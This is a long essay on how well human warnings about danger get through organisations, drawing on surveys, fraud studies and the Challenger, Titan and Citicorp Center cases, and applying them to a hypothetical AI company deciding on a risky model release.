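There is very little evidence on how often people see a danger and fail to recognise it. Surveys that ask employees whether they have observed misconduct miss those who saw the evidence and thought it was fine. This gap is serious for an AI company, because an engineer can read a transcript of a model behaving strangely and reasonably mistake the behaviour for a harmless bug.

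### Speaking

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time business classes at a large urban university. Thirty-four could recall at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue, as they saw it, with their bosses. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up in their current jobs.

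Interviewees' reasons for staying silent were mostly about how other people would react or be affected. Fear of being labeled negatively, for example as a "troublemaker" or "complainer", came up in 30% of the interviews, and fear of damaging relationships in 27.5%. A quarter of interviewees thought speaking up would make no difference, 22.5% feared retaliation, and 20% worried about harming someone else. Banning every form of retaliation could therefore leave most of these reasons in place.

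The study is small, and the people who chose to take part may have had more to complain about than most. Many of the issues were fairly ordinary, such as pay or a lazy colleague. But a third of the interviewees had kept quiet about problems with how their organisation worked. One man at a non-profit said staff generally didn't tell project directors about flaws in the research process.

Larger surveys find that many witnesses do report. According to CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012), a national survey of US workers in 2011 found that 45% had observed wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who stayed silent, 46% cited fear of retaliation. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on more than 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies in 58 countries, found that half of the employees who witness misconduct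 report it. The two surveys covered different populations, so the lower figure doesn't show that reporting has declined.

People also overestimate their own willingness to speak. Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* reports that more than 85% of employees expect they would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who see it do. If a company asks its staff whether they would disclose a dangerous release, many more will therefore say yes than would do it.

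Senior people don't seem more willing to report misconduct. In the accounting firm EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members said that in the past two years they had had concerns about misconduct that they chose not to report, compared with 19% of employees. Directors may see more misconduct, but their silence is still worrying because employees are supposed to be able to rely on the board when every other internal route has failed.

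### Do witnesses stay silent together?

A reporting rate of one half is five times the rate in the worked example. If twenty witnesses each reported a problem half the time, independently, all of them would stay silent in only about one case in a million, so widely known problems would almost never go unreported.

Employees' decisions to stay silent do not seem to be independent of one another. Of the 34 people in Milliken and colleagues' study who had felt unable to speak, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Several had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. One decided not to approach the boss after hearing how he had answered a colleague with the same complaint. A single harsh response can silence everyone who hears about it, which engineers would call a common-cause failure.

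The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 34 were reporting their impressions of their colleagues, who could have complained in private without telling them. But some public cases look similar. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at the energy company Enron, testified after its collapse that its shaky finances were widely known and that a culture of intimidation kept people from raising the matter. She did warn her bosses, but Enron had a great many employees, and close to that many independent witnesses should have produced far more warnings.

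The surveys count individuals, so they cannot show how often a whole group stays silent. To measure that, a researcher would have to start from a known problem, find everyone who knew about it, and ask what each of them did.

### Who actually reveals fraud?

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 known cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They did not look for people who had witnessed fraud and stayed silent. They read roughly 800 news articles about each case to identify who first brought it to light. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's own management or board. Employees revealed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5%, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

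Employees did better than the auditors, whose job is to examine the accounts. But someone else exposed five out of six frauds, which is a reason not to rely on employees if several of them knew about nearly every fraud. The study may undercount employees somewhat, because a journalist who broke a story could have had a secret tip from inside. It also credits only whoever started the scandal, so Enron is credited to the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Watkins.

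Money made a large difference. Under a US law against defrauding the government, people who provide relevant information can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These suits are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. This fits the volunteer's dilemma, in which a larger b or a smaller c makes silence less likely. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap remained when the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical an industry's companies were. A smaller share of lawsuits were also frivolous in healthcare, which is some evidence that rewards don't just attract false accusations.

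ACFE's 2026 report gives higher figures. It covers 2,402 fraud cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips first revealed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

However, neither study measures how likely employees are to reveal a fraud they know about, because both include only discovered frauds. Suppose employees know about 100 frauds, and 20 are discovered, 9 of them through a tip. Tips then account for 45% of detections, close to ACFE's figure, but only 9% of the frauds employees know about are discovered through a tip. Nobody can calculate the real percentage, because nobody knows how many frauds go undetected.

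### What happens to people who speak

In the 2011 survey, 22% of the US workers who had reported wrongdoing said they experienced retaliation. BriefGlance's *A Third of US Workers Fear Retaliation for Reporting Misconduct* gives a second-hand figure of 46% from a 2023 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative. Jaeger, who writes about corporate compliance, says that survey covered more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries. Because the first figure is for the US alone and the second is worldwide, the two don't show a trend.

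Dyck and colleagues found much worse outcomes for employees who spoke up. Among those whose names became public, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pressured them into quitting or significantly changed their duties because of what they revealed. One whistleblower's lawyer said his client would never work in corporate America again. The sample is tiny, though. Employees stayed anonymous in 37% of the 27 employee cases (the paper's introduction says 45%), which leaves about 17 named employees, so the 82% represents about 14 people.

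The kinds of reports involved can explain the difference between 22% and 82%. Most reports in a general survey go to a manager and concern something the company can deal with quietly, while the employees in the fraud study exposed their own executives in cases that cost the company millions. A disclosure about a dangerous AI release would be more like the fraud cases. Dyck and colleagues add that the harm to employees who speak up may be even greater than the data show, because those who expected to suffer too much never came forward.

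Retaliation can also deter employees who never experience it. Outten & Golden, a law firm with a whistleblower practice, cites survey results in which 59% of the employees who would not report misconduct gave fear of retaliation as a reason. More than a fifth of those who knew their employer had a policy against retaliation doubted that the employer would enforce it. An employer can have few cases of retaliation because employees are too frightened to report misconduct. NAVEX (2026), which sells reporting systems to companies, warns boards not to treat a low number of retaliation reports as proof of low risk.

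### Belief

Companies that run hotlines track a "substantiation rate", the share of investigated reports that investigators confirm. NAVEX says the median rate among its customers reached a record in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025. This rate is the closest thing to a measure of how often reports are believed, but it is a rough one, because an unsubstantiated report may have been false, or it may have been true and the investigators missed the problem or preferred not to find it.

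There is better, though indirect, evidence that whether people believe an accusation depends on who makes it. In the fraud study, half of the financial analysts who exposed a fraud were already in a prestigious national ranking, compared with about 10% of the other analysts who followed the same companies. Of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers revealed, 10 appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. Dyck and colleagues suggest that perhaps only people who already have credibility can get others to believe such an accusation. Famous newspapers may also get better tips and worry less about losing advertisers, so credibility is probably not the whole explanation.

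Most employees have no such reputation to draw on. Nearly a third of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave their own inexperience, short tenure or low rank as a reason for staying silent. Employees who do speak up also have to persuade someone who may not want to hear the warning. ACFE found that 32% of whistleblowers who reported to a person instead of through a formal channel went to their direct supervisor, the most common choice. In the cyberattack example, that supervisor's bonus may depend on the release.

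One disclosure can also affect whether people believe the next. Milliken and colleagues argue that an employee labeled a "troublemaker" loses trust and credibility, so that others hear even an innocent question as an attempt to stir things up. If an evaluator has already raised three minor concerns this year, people may ignore a fourth about the cyberattacks.

### Acting in time

Tips find more frauds than any other method, but they are not especially fast. Frauds found through a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, the same as those found by accident. The median was 7 months for frauds found by automated transaction monitoring and 6 months for those found by surveillance. These two methods may catch simpler frauds, which could explain part of the difference. But employees may also spend months deciding whether to risk their jobs by reporting, a delay that automated monitoring avoids.

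Delay was longest when the culprits were powerful. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners or executives 23. This weakens the case for relying on disclosure to stop a dangerous release, because executives usually decide whether to release.

A late tip about fraud still prevents further losses, which ACFE estimates at $9,400 a month for the typical case. But a late warning about an AI model may achieve nothing, and the median of 12 months that it takes to detect fraud would be too slow if the model's release were three weeks away. If the company has published the model's weights, which are the numbers that let anyone run it, nobody can recall the copies. Even if the company can withdraw the model, one successful attack on a power grid could do most of the damage before it does so.

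### From fraud to uncertain risks

Almost all the numbers above concern misconduct, and most of the detection data concern fraud. For several reasons, they may not carry over to warnings about dangerous technology.

ACFE defines occupational fraud as deliberate misuse of an employer's resources for personal enrichment. The culprit knowingly breaks a rule, and there is usually a false document that gives whoever finds it good evidence. By contrast, whether a model's safeguards will hold against skilled attackers is a matter of judgement, and two honest experts can disagree about the same test results. An employee who isn't sure of being right has less reason to speak and will be harder to believe.

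The employer's interests are different too. In ACFE's cases the employer is the victim, so an employee who reports a thieving colleague is helping the company. With a dangerous release, the company's leaders have chosen the risk and expect to profit from it. The frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied are a better comparison in this respect, and employees did worse at exposing them.

It is also much harder to prove a warning right than a report of missing money, which investigators can often confirm by checking the accounts. Suppose an evaluator correctly says that a release has a 10% chance of leading to a major attack. Nine times out of ten no attack follows, and her colleagues will probably remember her as the person who delayed the product for nothing. If the company strengthens the safeguards and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether she prevented one. In both cases, people have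 less reason to believe her next warning.

Safety concerns are in some ways easier to disclose than fraud. Reporting a fraud means accusing someone of a crime, but an evaluator can say that a safeguard looks weak without accusing anyone. Several of the people whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed felt able to discuss specific tasks and projects with their bosses, though not wider problems with the organisation. An AI company also pays some of its staff to look for dangers, while an ordinary company pays only its audit and compliance teams to look for fraud. So doubts about a particular test might reach a manager more often than the surveys of misconduct suggest.

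In the hypothetical cyberattack case, the fraud data are a reasonable guide to how the company's misstatement of its test results might be exposed. The weak safeguards are the part of the case that could hurt people, but whether they are too weak is a matter of judgement, so the chance that a report about them is believed could easily be lower than the one half in the worked example.

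## What happened when engineers warned of a disaster?

Figures like ACFE's are hard to find for warnings about technical dangers, so most of what people know about such warnings comes from individual cases. Three of the best known involve a space shuttle, a submersible and a skyscraper. In each, an engineer saw a danger, understood it and told someone, completing the first three steps of the five-step chain, but the listeners' responses differed.

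### Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol made for the US space agency, NASA. Two rubber O-rings were meant to seal each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, used documents and testimony to reconstruct the decision to launch.

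NASA had known for years that the O-rings could fail. In July 1985, after a flight on which even the second ring in a joint had eroded, NASA put a constraint on later launches. This institutional control should have held up each flight until someone dealt with the problem. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, could waive it, and did so six times in a row. The senior officials who approved launches didn't know the constraint existed.

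On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch time would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past them. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that colder rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. They told Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who asked for a teleconference with NASA and for Thiokol's engineers, rather than its programme managers, to make the decision.

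The main call began at about 8:45 that evening. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol manager who signed its readiness documents, said he couldn't recommend a launch either. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. The warning was working at this point because Thiokol had the power, in practice, to stop the launch and was using it.

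Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning, and Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, which became about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, used a sketch and photographs to argue against the launch again, but stopped when they decided nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision, and at about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he had done all he could and that managers had the right to overrule him.

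The engineers lost the argument partly because NASA wanted them to prove that the launch was unsafe. Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that soot had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night it had to show that they weren't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, noted that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held on the actual flight. AI evaluators face a similar task if their company will release a model unless they can prove that it is dangerous.

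The officials with the most power to stop the launch never heard the objection. Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to take it to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, although a colleague had urged him to. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about rough seas where ships were due to recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy said this was because the cold broke no formal launch rule and his level had resolved the matter. The launch director, Gene Thomas, told the commission that he would not have launched if he had known. It would have been hard for him to say anything else after seven people had died, but the Rogers Commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

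The five-step chain overestimates the chance that a warning gets through in a case like this, because it includes only one listener. In a hierarchy, every manager along the way has to believe the warning and pass it on. If three managers in a row each do so 80% of the time, the warning reaches the top only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards. It traced the problem with the joint back to long before the eve of the launch, finding that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the design fault, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

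The controls on *Challenger* ignored a good warning, but they were also flawed themselves. The booster project didn't class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the erosion never entered the log that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention. On the morning of the launch, inspectors measured about 8°F (−13°C) on part of the right-hand booster and didn't report it, because no launch rule mentioned surface temperature. The controls and the disclosure failed through a common cause, Mulloy's office, which had a say in what counted as an anomaly, could waive the constraint, and received the engineers' warning.

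### Titan

OceanGate built the submersible *Titan* to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. The submersible's hull was made largely of carbon fibre, an unusual material for deep dives. GeekWire identifies the employee who challenged the design as David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, whose job was to keep crew and clients safe. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) doesn't name him.

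On 18 January 2018, Lochridge submitted an inspection report that listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. OceanGate had not yet put people in the vessel, and he wanted no trials until the company had dealt with the problems. The next day he argued for more tests of the hull in a two-hour meeting with the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and other managers. Four days later OceanGate fired him. The dismissal letter said that he and Rush were at an impasse over the hull.

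Rush recorded the meeting, so he certainly heard Lochridge's warning. The warning failed because Lochridge was responsible for safety but had no authority to stop Rush, who as chief executive could remove him.

On 6 February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, that his dismissal was illegal retaliation under the Seaman's Protection Act. Later that month an OSHA investigator emailed the complaint to a Coast Guard official who had once handled such cases. The email never arrived, although the official received other messages from OSHA before and after it.

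In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him among other things of giving OSHA confidential information. The investigator saw the lawsuit as a "big red flag", because companies use such suits to intimidate people who complain to the government. But the investigator had a large backlog, and OSHA collected evidence from both sides but never started its investigation. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December, worn down by the legal battle and the lack of progress. In 2025 he told GeekWire that OSHA had been "handed everything" and had let him and others down.

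Even a prompt investigation might not have dealt with the hull. The Seaman's Protection Act forbids retaliation, so OSHA mainly had to determine whether OceanGate had fired Lochridge unlawfully. The hull's safety was a matter for the Coast Guard, which inspects vessels. Lochridge never contacted the Coast Guard directly, so his disclosure could reach it only if OSHA passed it on, and OSHA relied on one email to do so.

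Other people warned Rush too. In March 2018, more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging him to follow the industry's safety practices. The Marine Technology Society didn't formally send it because of its own rules, but Rush saw a draft and phoned to complain. The additional warnings made little difference because they all went to Rush.

One warning worked for a while. In spring 2019, Rush asked OceanGate's director of engineering to approve dives to the *Titanic*. The director refused because the hull was flexing too much and its sensors were giving alarms, so Rush scheduled more test dives. In May a pilot found a crack in the hull, and OceanGate eventually retired that hull. The director had something close to the authority to stop dives as long as Rush wanted his approval. OceanGate fired him soon afterwards. According to the director, Rush said that someone had to take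 the blame for the cracked hull and that it wouldn't be Rush. In 2023 the company had no director of engineering.

*Titan* imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and four others. The hull that failed was a replacement built after Lochridge had left, so his report could not have identified its particular flaws, but his demand for thorough testing before anyone went inside applied to both hulls. AP's *Faulty engineering led to implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage* (2025) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board blamed faulty engineering that had produced a hull with multiple anomalies. At a public hearing in 2024, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), Lochridge called an accident "inevitable". His 2018 report shows that he had raised serious concerns before the implosion, although hindsight may have made him sound more certain at the hearing.

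The U.S. Coast Guard calls the lack of a timely OSHA investigation a missed opportunity. It says early government intervention *may* have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its *Titanic* plans. This caution is reasonable, since Rush was determined to continue and had five more years to find a way around the rules.

The report is more definite about oversight. No government or certification body had registered, certified or inspected *Titan*. OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists" and took advantage of a US category for research vessels that was apparently never meant for submersibles. The investigators list weak regulation among the causes of the accident, along with a workplace where the threat of dismissal discouraged people from raising safety concerns.

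OSHA now sends such complaints to a group inbox that Coast Guard staff monitor in shifts. This makes another disclosure less likely to get lost, but it helps only if somebody complains. The investigators also recommend that research submersibles meet the inspection rules for passenger vessels. If that requirement had applied to *Titan* and officials had enforced it, OceanGate would have had to satisfy an inspector whether or not Lochridge spoke up.

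### Citicorp Center

The Citicorp Center in Manhattan, a 59-storey tower completed in 1977, had a church at one corner of its site. The structural engineer William LeMessurier therefore put the main columns at the middle of each side, according to Penn State's *Citicorp Center*. The tower stood on nine-storey stilts, and its corners jutted out 72 feet (22 metres). Diagonal braces carried the load to the columns.

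In most square buildings, the columns are at the corners and the worst wind is one that hits a face directly. In June 1978 a Princeton engineering student, Diane Hartley, completed a thesis on the Citicorp Center tower. According to AIA Trust's *LeMessurier Stands Tall* (2016), she got the plans from LeMessurier's firm and calculated that "quartering" winds, which blow towards a corner, would cause much higher stresses. A student also phoned LeMessurier, who replied that the columns were ideally placed to resist quartering winds, according to Engineers Ireland's *Citicorp Center tower how failure was averted*. It isn't settled which student or students prompted him to recheck the design, and the architect Lee DeCarolis has since published a recollection of his own role.

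When LeMessurier looked again, he found two problems, neither of which would have caused concern alone. *Citicorp Center engineering crisis* reports a 40% increase in wind loads and a 160% increase in the load at the joints, which the builders had bolted together. According to ENR, the building therefore had a one-in-16 chance of failing if powerful winds struck it diagonally.

In the usual account, LeMessurier warned the architect and then the bank's senior executives, who had the authority to order repairs. Welders strengthened the joints at night that summer, while the bank kept the reason secret.

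LeMessurier was much easier to believe than Boisjoly or Lochridge. He had designed the structure, so he was reporting his own mistake, which engineers have little reason to invent. He could quantify the danger and offer a repair that didn't require the bank to close the tower. He also spoke directly to people who could order the work, so he didn't depend on managers to pass on his warning.

It also helped that the bank owned the tower and would have suffered badly if it had fallen. Thiokol's managers, by contrast, were worried about displeasing a customer, and Rush's business depended on the dives that Lochridge wanted to delay. In this respect Citicorp resembles the employers in ACFE's fraud cases, who are the victims of the fraud.

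This was still an unreliable way to find a structural flaw. The tower was already finished, and the firm's ordinary checks had not led to a repair. If LeMessurier had stuck to his first answer, the bank might never have heard of the problem. Nobody told the people who worked in or near the building why welders were there. *Citicorp Center engineering crisis* cites the objection that it is wrong to withhold such information from thousands of people, and the reply that evacuation plans were ready and no severe windstorm came. The plans are the better defence, because nobody could have predicted the weather.

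#### Was the tower in danger?

Later research suggests that the repairs may have been unnecessary. NIST, the US standards agency, says its researchers calculated that if the tower was safe in winds hitting its faces, it was also safe in winds hitting its corners, whether its joints were bolted or welded. *Citicorp Building repairs revisited* (Duthinh, 2018) suggests that the history of the design and repairs may need another look.

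These publications describe the same research, so they don't confirm each other. According to Engineers Ireland's *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, the researchers used wind-tunnel data from a model of similar proportions, not the tower itself. They also assumed that the original design was safe against winds on its faces. The size of the danger is therefore still uncertain.

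If they are right, one of the most famous successful warnings in engineering was a false alarm. LeMessurier would still have acted well, because his calculations in 1978 showed a serious danger and the welding was a small burden compared with a possible collapse. But the case would show only that a warning can lead to action, not that this one prevented a disaster. The bank acted on a warning that may have been mistaken, while NASA overrode one that was correct, so who gave the warning and what the listeners stood to lose seem to have mattered more than whether it was true.

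### Warnings that leave no inquiry

Official inquiries mostly follow disasters, so reading only about *Challenger* and *Titan* can give the impression that companies nearly always ignore their engineers. When an engineer reports a cracked part and a manager replaces it, there is no accident and nobody appoints a commission. The Citicorp repairs, the best-known example of a warning that worked, stayed secret for 17 years until a *New Yorker* article in 1995, according to ENR.

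Looking only at warnings that became public can make managers seem to ignore engineers more often than they do. Suppose engineers give 100 correct warnings, and managers act on 80 of them. Of the 20 that managers ignore, 5 lead to accidents and public inquiries. One of the 80 that managers acted on also becomes public by chance. The public then knows of six warnings, five of which were ignored, so managers appear to ignore 83% of warnings when they ignore 20%.

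If managers ignored 60 of the warnings instead and the other odds stayed the same, the true failure rate would triple, but the rate in the public record would rise only to about 97%. Accident reports are therefore a poor guide to whether managers have become better or worse at listening.

Ignored warnings are also easy to overlook when luck prevents a disaster. Shuttles flew safely many times with O-rings that NASA knew to be unreliable. Counting these cases would add failures to the record, but the true failure rate could not be higher than the rate among accidents, because almost every warning that precedes an accident has failed by definition.

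Hindsight also makes the correct warning look easier to pick out than it was. The night before the *Challenger* launch, McDonald gave three reasons to delay: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad and rough seas. Rockwell, another contractor, also thought the ice made a launch unsafe. If ice had destroyed the shuttle, the inquiry would have focused on Rockwell's engineers, and few people today would have heard of Boisjoly. Managers who stopped for every concern might never launch anything, so overriding one does not by itself show that a manager was reckless.

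A fair estimate of the failure rate would need a list of warnings recorded before the outcome was known, including mistaken warnings and those that led to unpublicized repairs. Companies rarely publish such lists. Some detailed public records cover warnings that were not followed by a disaster, such as those for the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, but they are much less common than accident reports.

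At Thiokol, several well-informed engineers warned of a specific danger in time, through the proper channel and with their vice president's support, yet the launch went ahead. A company therefore can't assume that it is safe because it employs such people. The three cases don't show that controls are more reliable than disclosure, since NASA's launch constraint failed too. But a company can use them to look for weaknesses in its own procedures, even without knowing how often warnings fail elsewhere. It can check whether the manager who hears a safety objection can also waive the rule, as Mulloy could, and whether the chief executive can fire the person whose approval a test requires.

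## What makes internal reporting work?

Suppose the evaluator in the cyberattack example finds the problem three weeks before release and reports it internally. Someone has to receive her report (intake), work out how to follow it up (triage), investigate it, decide what to do, and tell her the result (feedback). The company can lose the warning at any of these stages.

Two standards set out how organisations should handle such reports. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 37002, a voluntary guideline, in 2021. Vandekerckhove, who led the group that developed it, describes it in *Whistleblowing Management Systems and Speak-Up Cultures* (2026) as a consensus on best practice, to which more than 160 experts from 35 countries contributed. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is binding and requires every organisation with at least 50 workers to run an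 internal channel. By September 2024, all member states had passed laws to implement it. However, Vandekerckhove's data suggest that organisations generally manage their channels badly.

### Following one report

The evaluator needs to be able to report to someone outside the chain of command that wants the release. Vandekerckhove advises that whoever handles reports should have no conflict of interest, a mandate to act impartially, and direct access to top management and the board. He also wants companies to offer more than one channel, but not a separate one for each type of wrongdoing, because classifying the problem isn't the reporter's job. An evaluator could reasonably call a weak safeguard a security problem, a legal problem or a product defect, and her warning should not be lost because she picked the wrong form.

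The channel should also accept reports about more than illegal acts. The EU directive covers breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety and nuclear safety, and national laws can go further. But an employee can know that a model is dangerous without knowing whether releasing it is illegal. If the channel took only reports of illegal acts, she might need a lawyer before she could warn anyone, and the company could close the case by showing that it had broken no law. Vandekerckhove recommends that the channel cover at least any breach of the organisation's own policies. Even that may be too narrow for an AI company whose policies don't mention a new kind of danger, so "any serious danger" seems a better rule. Under the directive, contractors, trainees and suppliers' staff must also be able to use the channel, which matters if the evaluator works for an outside firm.

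An employee who reports a danger may want to stay anonymous. An anonymous note that the new model can attack power grids isn't much use if nobody can ask the writer which test showed this. If the reporting system carries messages both ways without revealing her name, investigators can ask her, and she can attach the test logs. Some managers distrust anonymous reports, but Vandekerckhove answers that any report can lead to evidence, even though it isn't evidence in itself. Anonymity offers less protection in a small team. If only three people ran the test, their manager can probably guess who reported the result.

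According to Vandekerckhove, the handler uses triage to decide how to follow up a report, not whether to investigate it. The handler asks whether there is an immediate risk to safety, whether someone has reported the same thing before, whether evidence could disappear, and who might want to punish the reporter.

The EU directive gives the organisation seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to tell the reporter how it has handled it. Deadlines are useful because people who want a release can defeat a warning by never dealing with it. But these deadlines govern when the organisation must communicate with the reporter, not when it must remove the danger. The company could acknowledge the evaluator's report on day 7, release the model on day 21, explain on day 90 what it had done about the report, and comply with both. The deadline for acting on a warning about a dangerous release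 therefore has to depend on the release date.

The handler should also plan the evaluator's protection at triage, before anyone has harmed her. If she is later harmed, for example by losing a promotion, Vandekerckhove would have the organisation presume that her report was the reason unless convincing evidence shows otherwise. There is a good case for this presumption, because an employer has the personnel records and can nearly always find another explanation. Few Norwegian whistleblowers seem to succeed in the legal system, and one of the main difficulties is proving the link between the report and what happened afterwards, according to Brita Bjørkelo's chapter in Lewis and Vandekerckhove's *Selected Papers from the International Whistleblowing Research Network Conference* (2017).

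Norwegian law has required employers to have reporting procedures since 2007. Yet Bjørkelo cites a national study that found that, since 2010, fewer whistleblowers seemed to achieve any change, more met negative reactions, and more employees said they stayed silent out of fear. The study suggests that having procedures is not enough, though it doesn't show that they made things worse.

Whoever protects reporters has to be independent too. In another chapter of the same volume, Caroline Hunt-Matthes and Peter Gallo argue that the United Nations' ethics offices lacked independence between 2006 and 2016, and that fewer staff asked for protection as a result. Neither author is neutral, since Hunt-Matthes was a UN whistleblower and Gallo is a former UN investigator who became an outspoken critic. But their explanation is plausible, because people are unlikely to seek protection from an office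 they think answers to the managers they have accused.

Investigators need to be competent as well as independent. A compliance officer can check whether money is missing, but only someone who can rerun a safeguard's tests and try to break it can say whether it works. Vandekerckhove suggests considering outside investigators to avoid even the appearance of bias.

After the investigators reach a finding, the handler makes recommendations to the organisation's leaders, who decide what to do. Leaders who want to release a technology may ignore the recommendations, so a channel for reports about dangerous technology needs to be backed by the authority to stop a release. For example, a company could hold any release while a serious safety report about it is open, unless the board overrides the hold in writing. The hold should begin at triage, since the investigation may take longer than three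 weeks.

Feedback helps keep the reporter's trust, because if she hears nothing she may assume nobody acted. It can also catch mistakes. If the handler tells the evaluator that the safeguard passed a second test, she may know that the testers left out the one method that had worked. Vandekerckhove thinks feedback is just as important when investigators do not confirm a report, because it can show the reporter where she may have been mistaken.

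Employees need a route outside the company in case the internal process fails. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) studied lawsuits under the US law against defrauding the government, and found that whistleblowers had reported internally first in only half of the cases. They were less likely to do so at firms with weaker governance, and those firms were also less likely to investigate internally and more likely to retaliate. So employees seem to have some sense of when an internal report would be wasted. An outside route can also make the internal one work better, because managers have more reason to deal with a report if the employee could otherwise take it to a regulator.

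### What the number of reports shows

A board that wants to know whether its channel works will probably look first at how many reports come in. In a NAVEX Global article (2018), researchers who had talked to compliance officers recalled that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports. According to the article, this is easy to achieve if employees don't know about the system or don't feel comfortable using it.

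The best evidence against that goal comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US listed companies, on matters such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft. NAVEX supplied the data, without names or the text of individual reports. Stubben and Welch measured how actively each firm used its system, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with what happened to the firm later.

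*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 firms. Firms that used their internal reporting systems more by one standard deviation (a measure of how much firms typically differ from the average) had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over the following three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. U4, an anti-corruption resource centre, adds that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines.

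A firm with more internal reports can face fewer lawsuits because the number of reports depends on both how many problems the firm has and what share of them employees report. If employees report 10% of the 100 problems at one firm and half of the 60 problems at another, the first firm receives 10 reports and the second receives 30. The second firm's managers can then fix those 30 problems before anyone sues.

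However, the study doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Firms that used their systems more were also older and more profitable, and in a subsample of large firms, they had stronger governance. Good managers might both encourage employees to speak up and avoid doing things that get the firm sued, in which case the firm would have had fewer lawsuits even without the hotline. Causation could also run the other way if firms that expect lawsuits discourage employees from putting complaints in writing.

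Stubben and Welch point out that a firm with more serious problems should have both more reports and more lawsuits. They found that firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which is more impressive given this bias. But good management could still explain both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits. A better test would be to promote the hotline at randomly chosen sites of one company and compare them with its other sites.

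Even if the effect is real, it concerns ordinary lawsuits. An AI company could settle harassment complaints early and still release a dangerous model. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that firms with more internal reports also had more reports to regulators. This is somewhat reassuring, since managers sometimes worry that a hotline will encourage employees to complain elsewhere.

### Why investigate when nobody has reported?

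A well-designed channel may still receive no reports if employees fear retaliation. Retaliation can be hard to prevent even if nobody leaks the reporter's name, because a manager may infer from an investigation that somebody talked. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) uses game theory to show how a company can make this inference harder.

The game has three players. An employee knows whether a manager is doing something wrong and decides whether to report it. An official above them, such as the head of audit, decides how often to investigate after a report and how often without one. The manager can't see whether the employee has reported, but he can see whether there is an investigation, and he can threaten to punish her if there is.

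Here is an example with invented numbers. A manager is hiding a danger that one employee knows about. An investigation would do him 10 units of harm. Punishing the employee harshly enough to silence her would do him another 40, because he would lose a skilled worker and might face a lawsuit. The company investigates every report. The manager tells the employee that he will punish her if anyone investigates.

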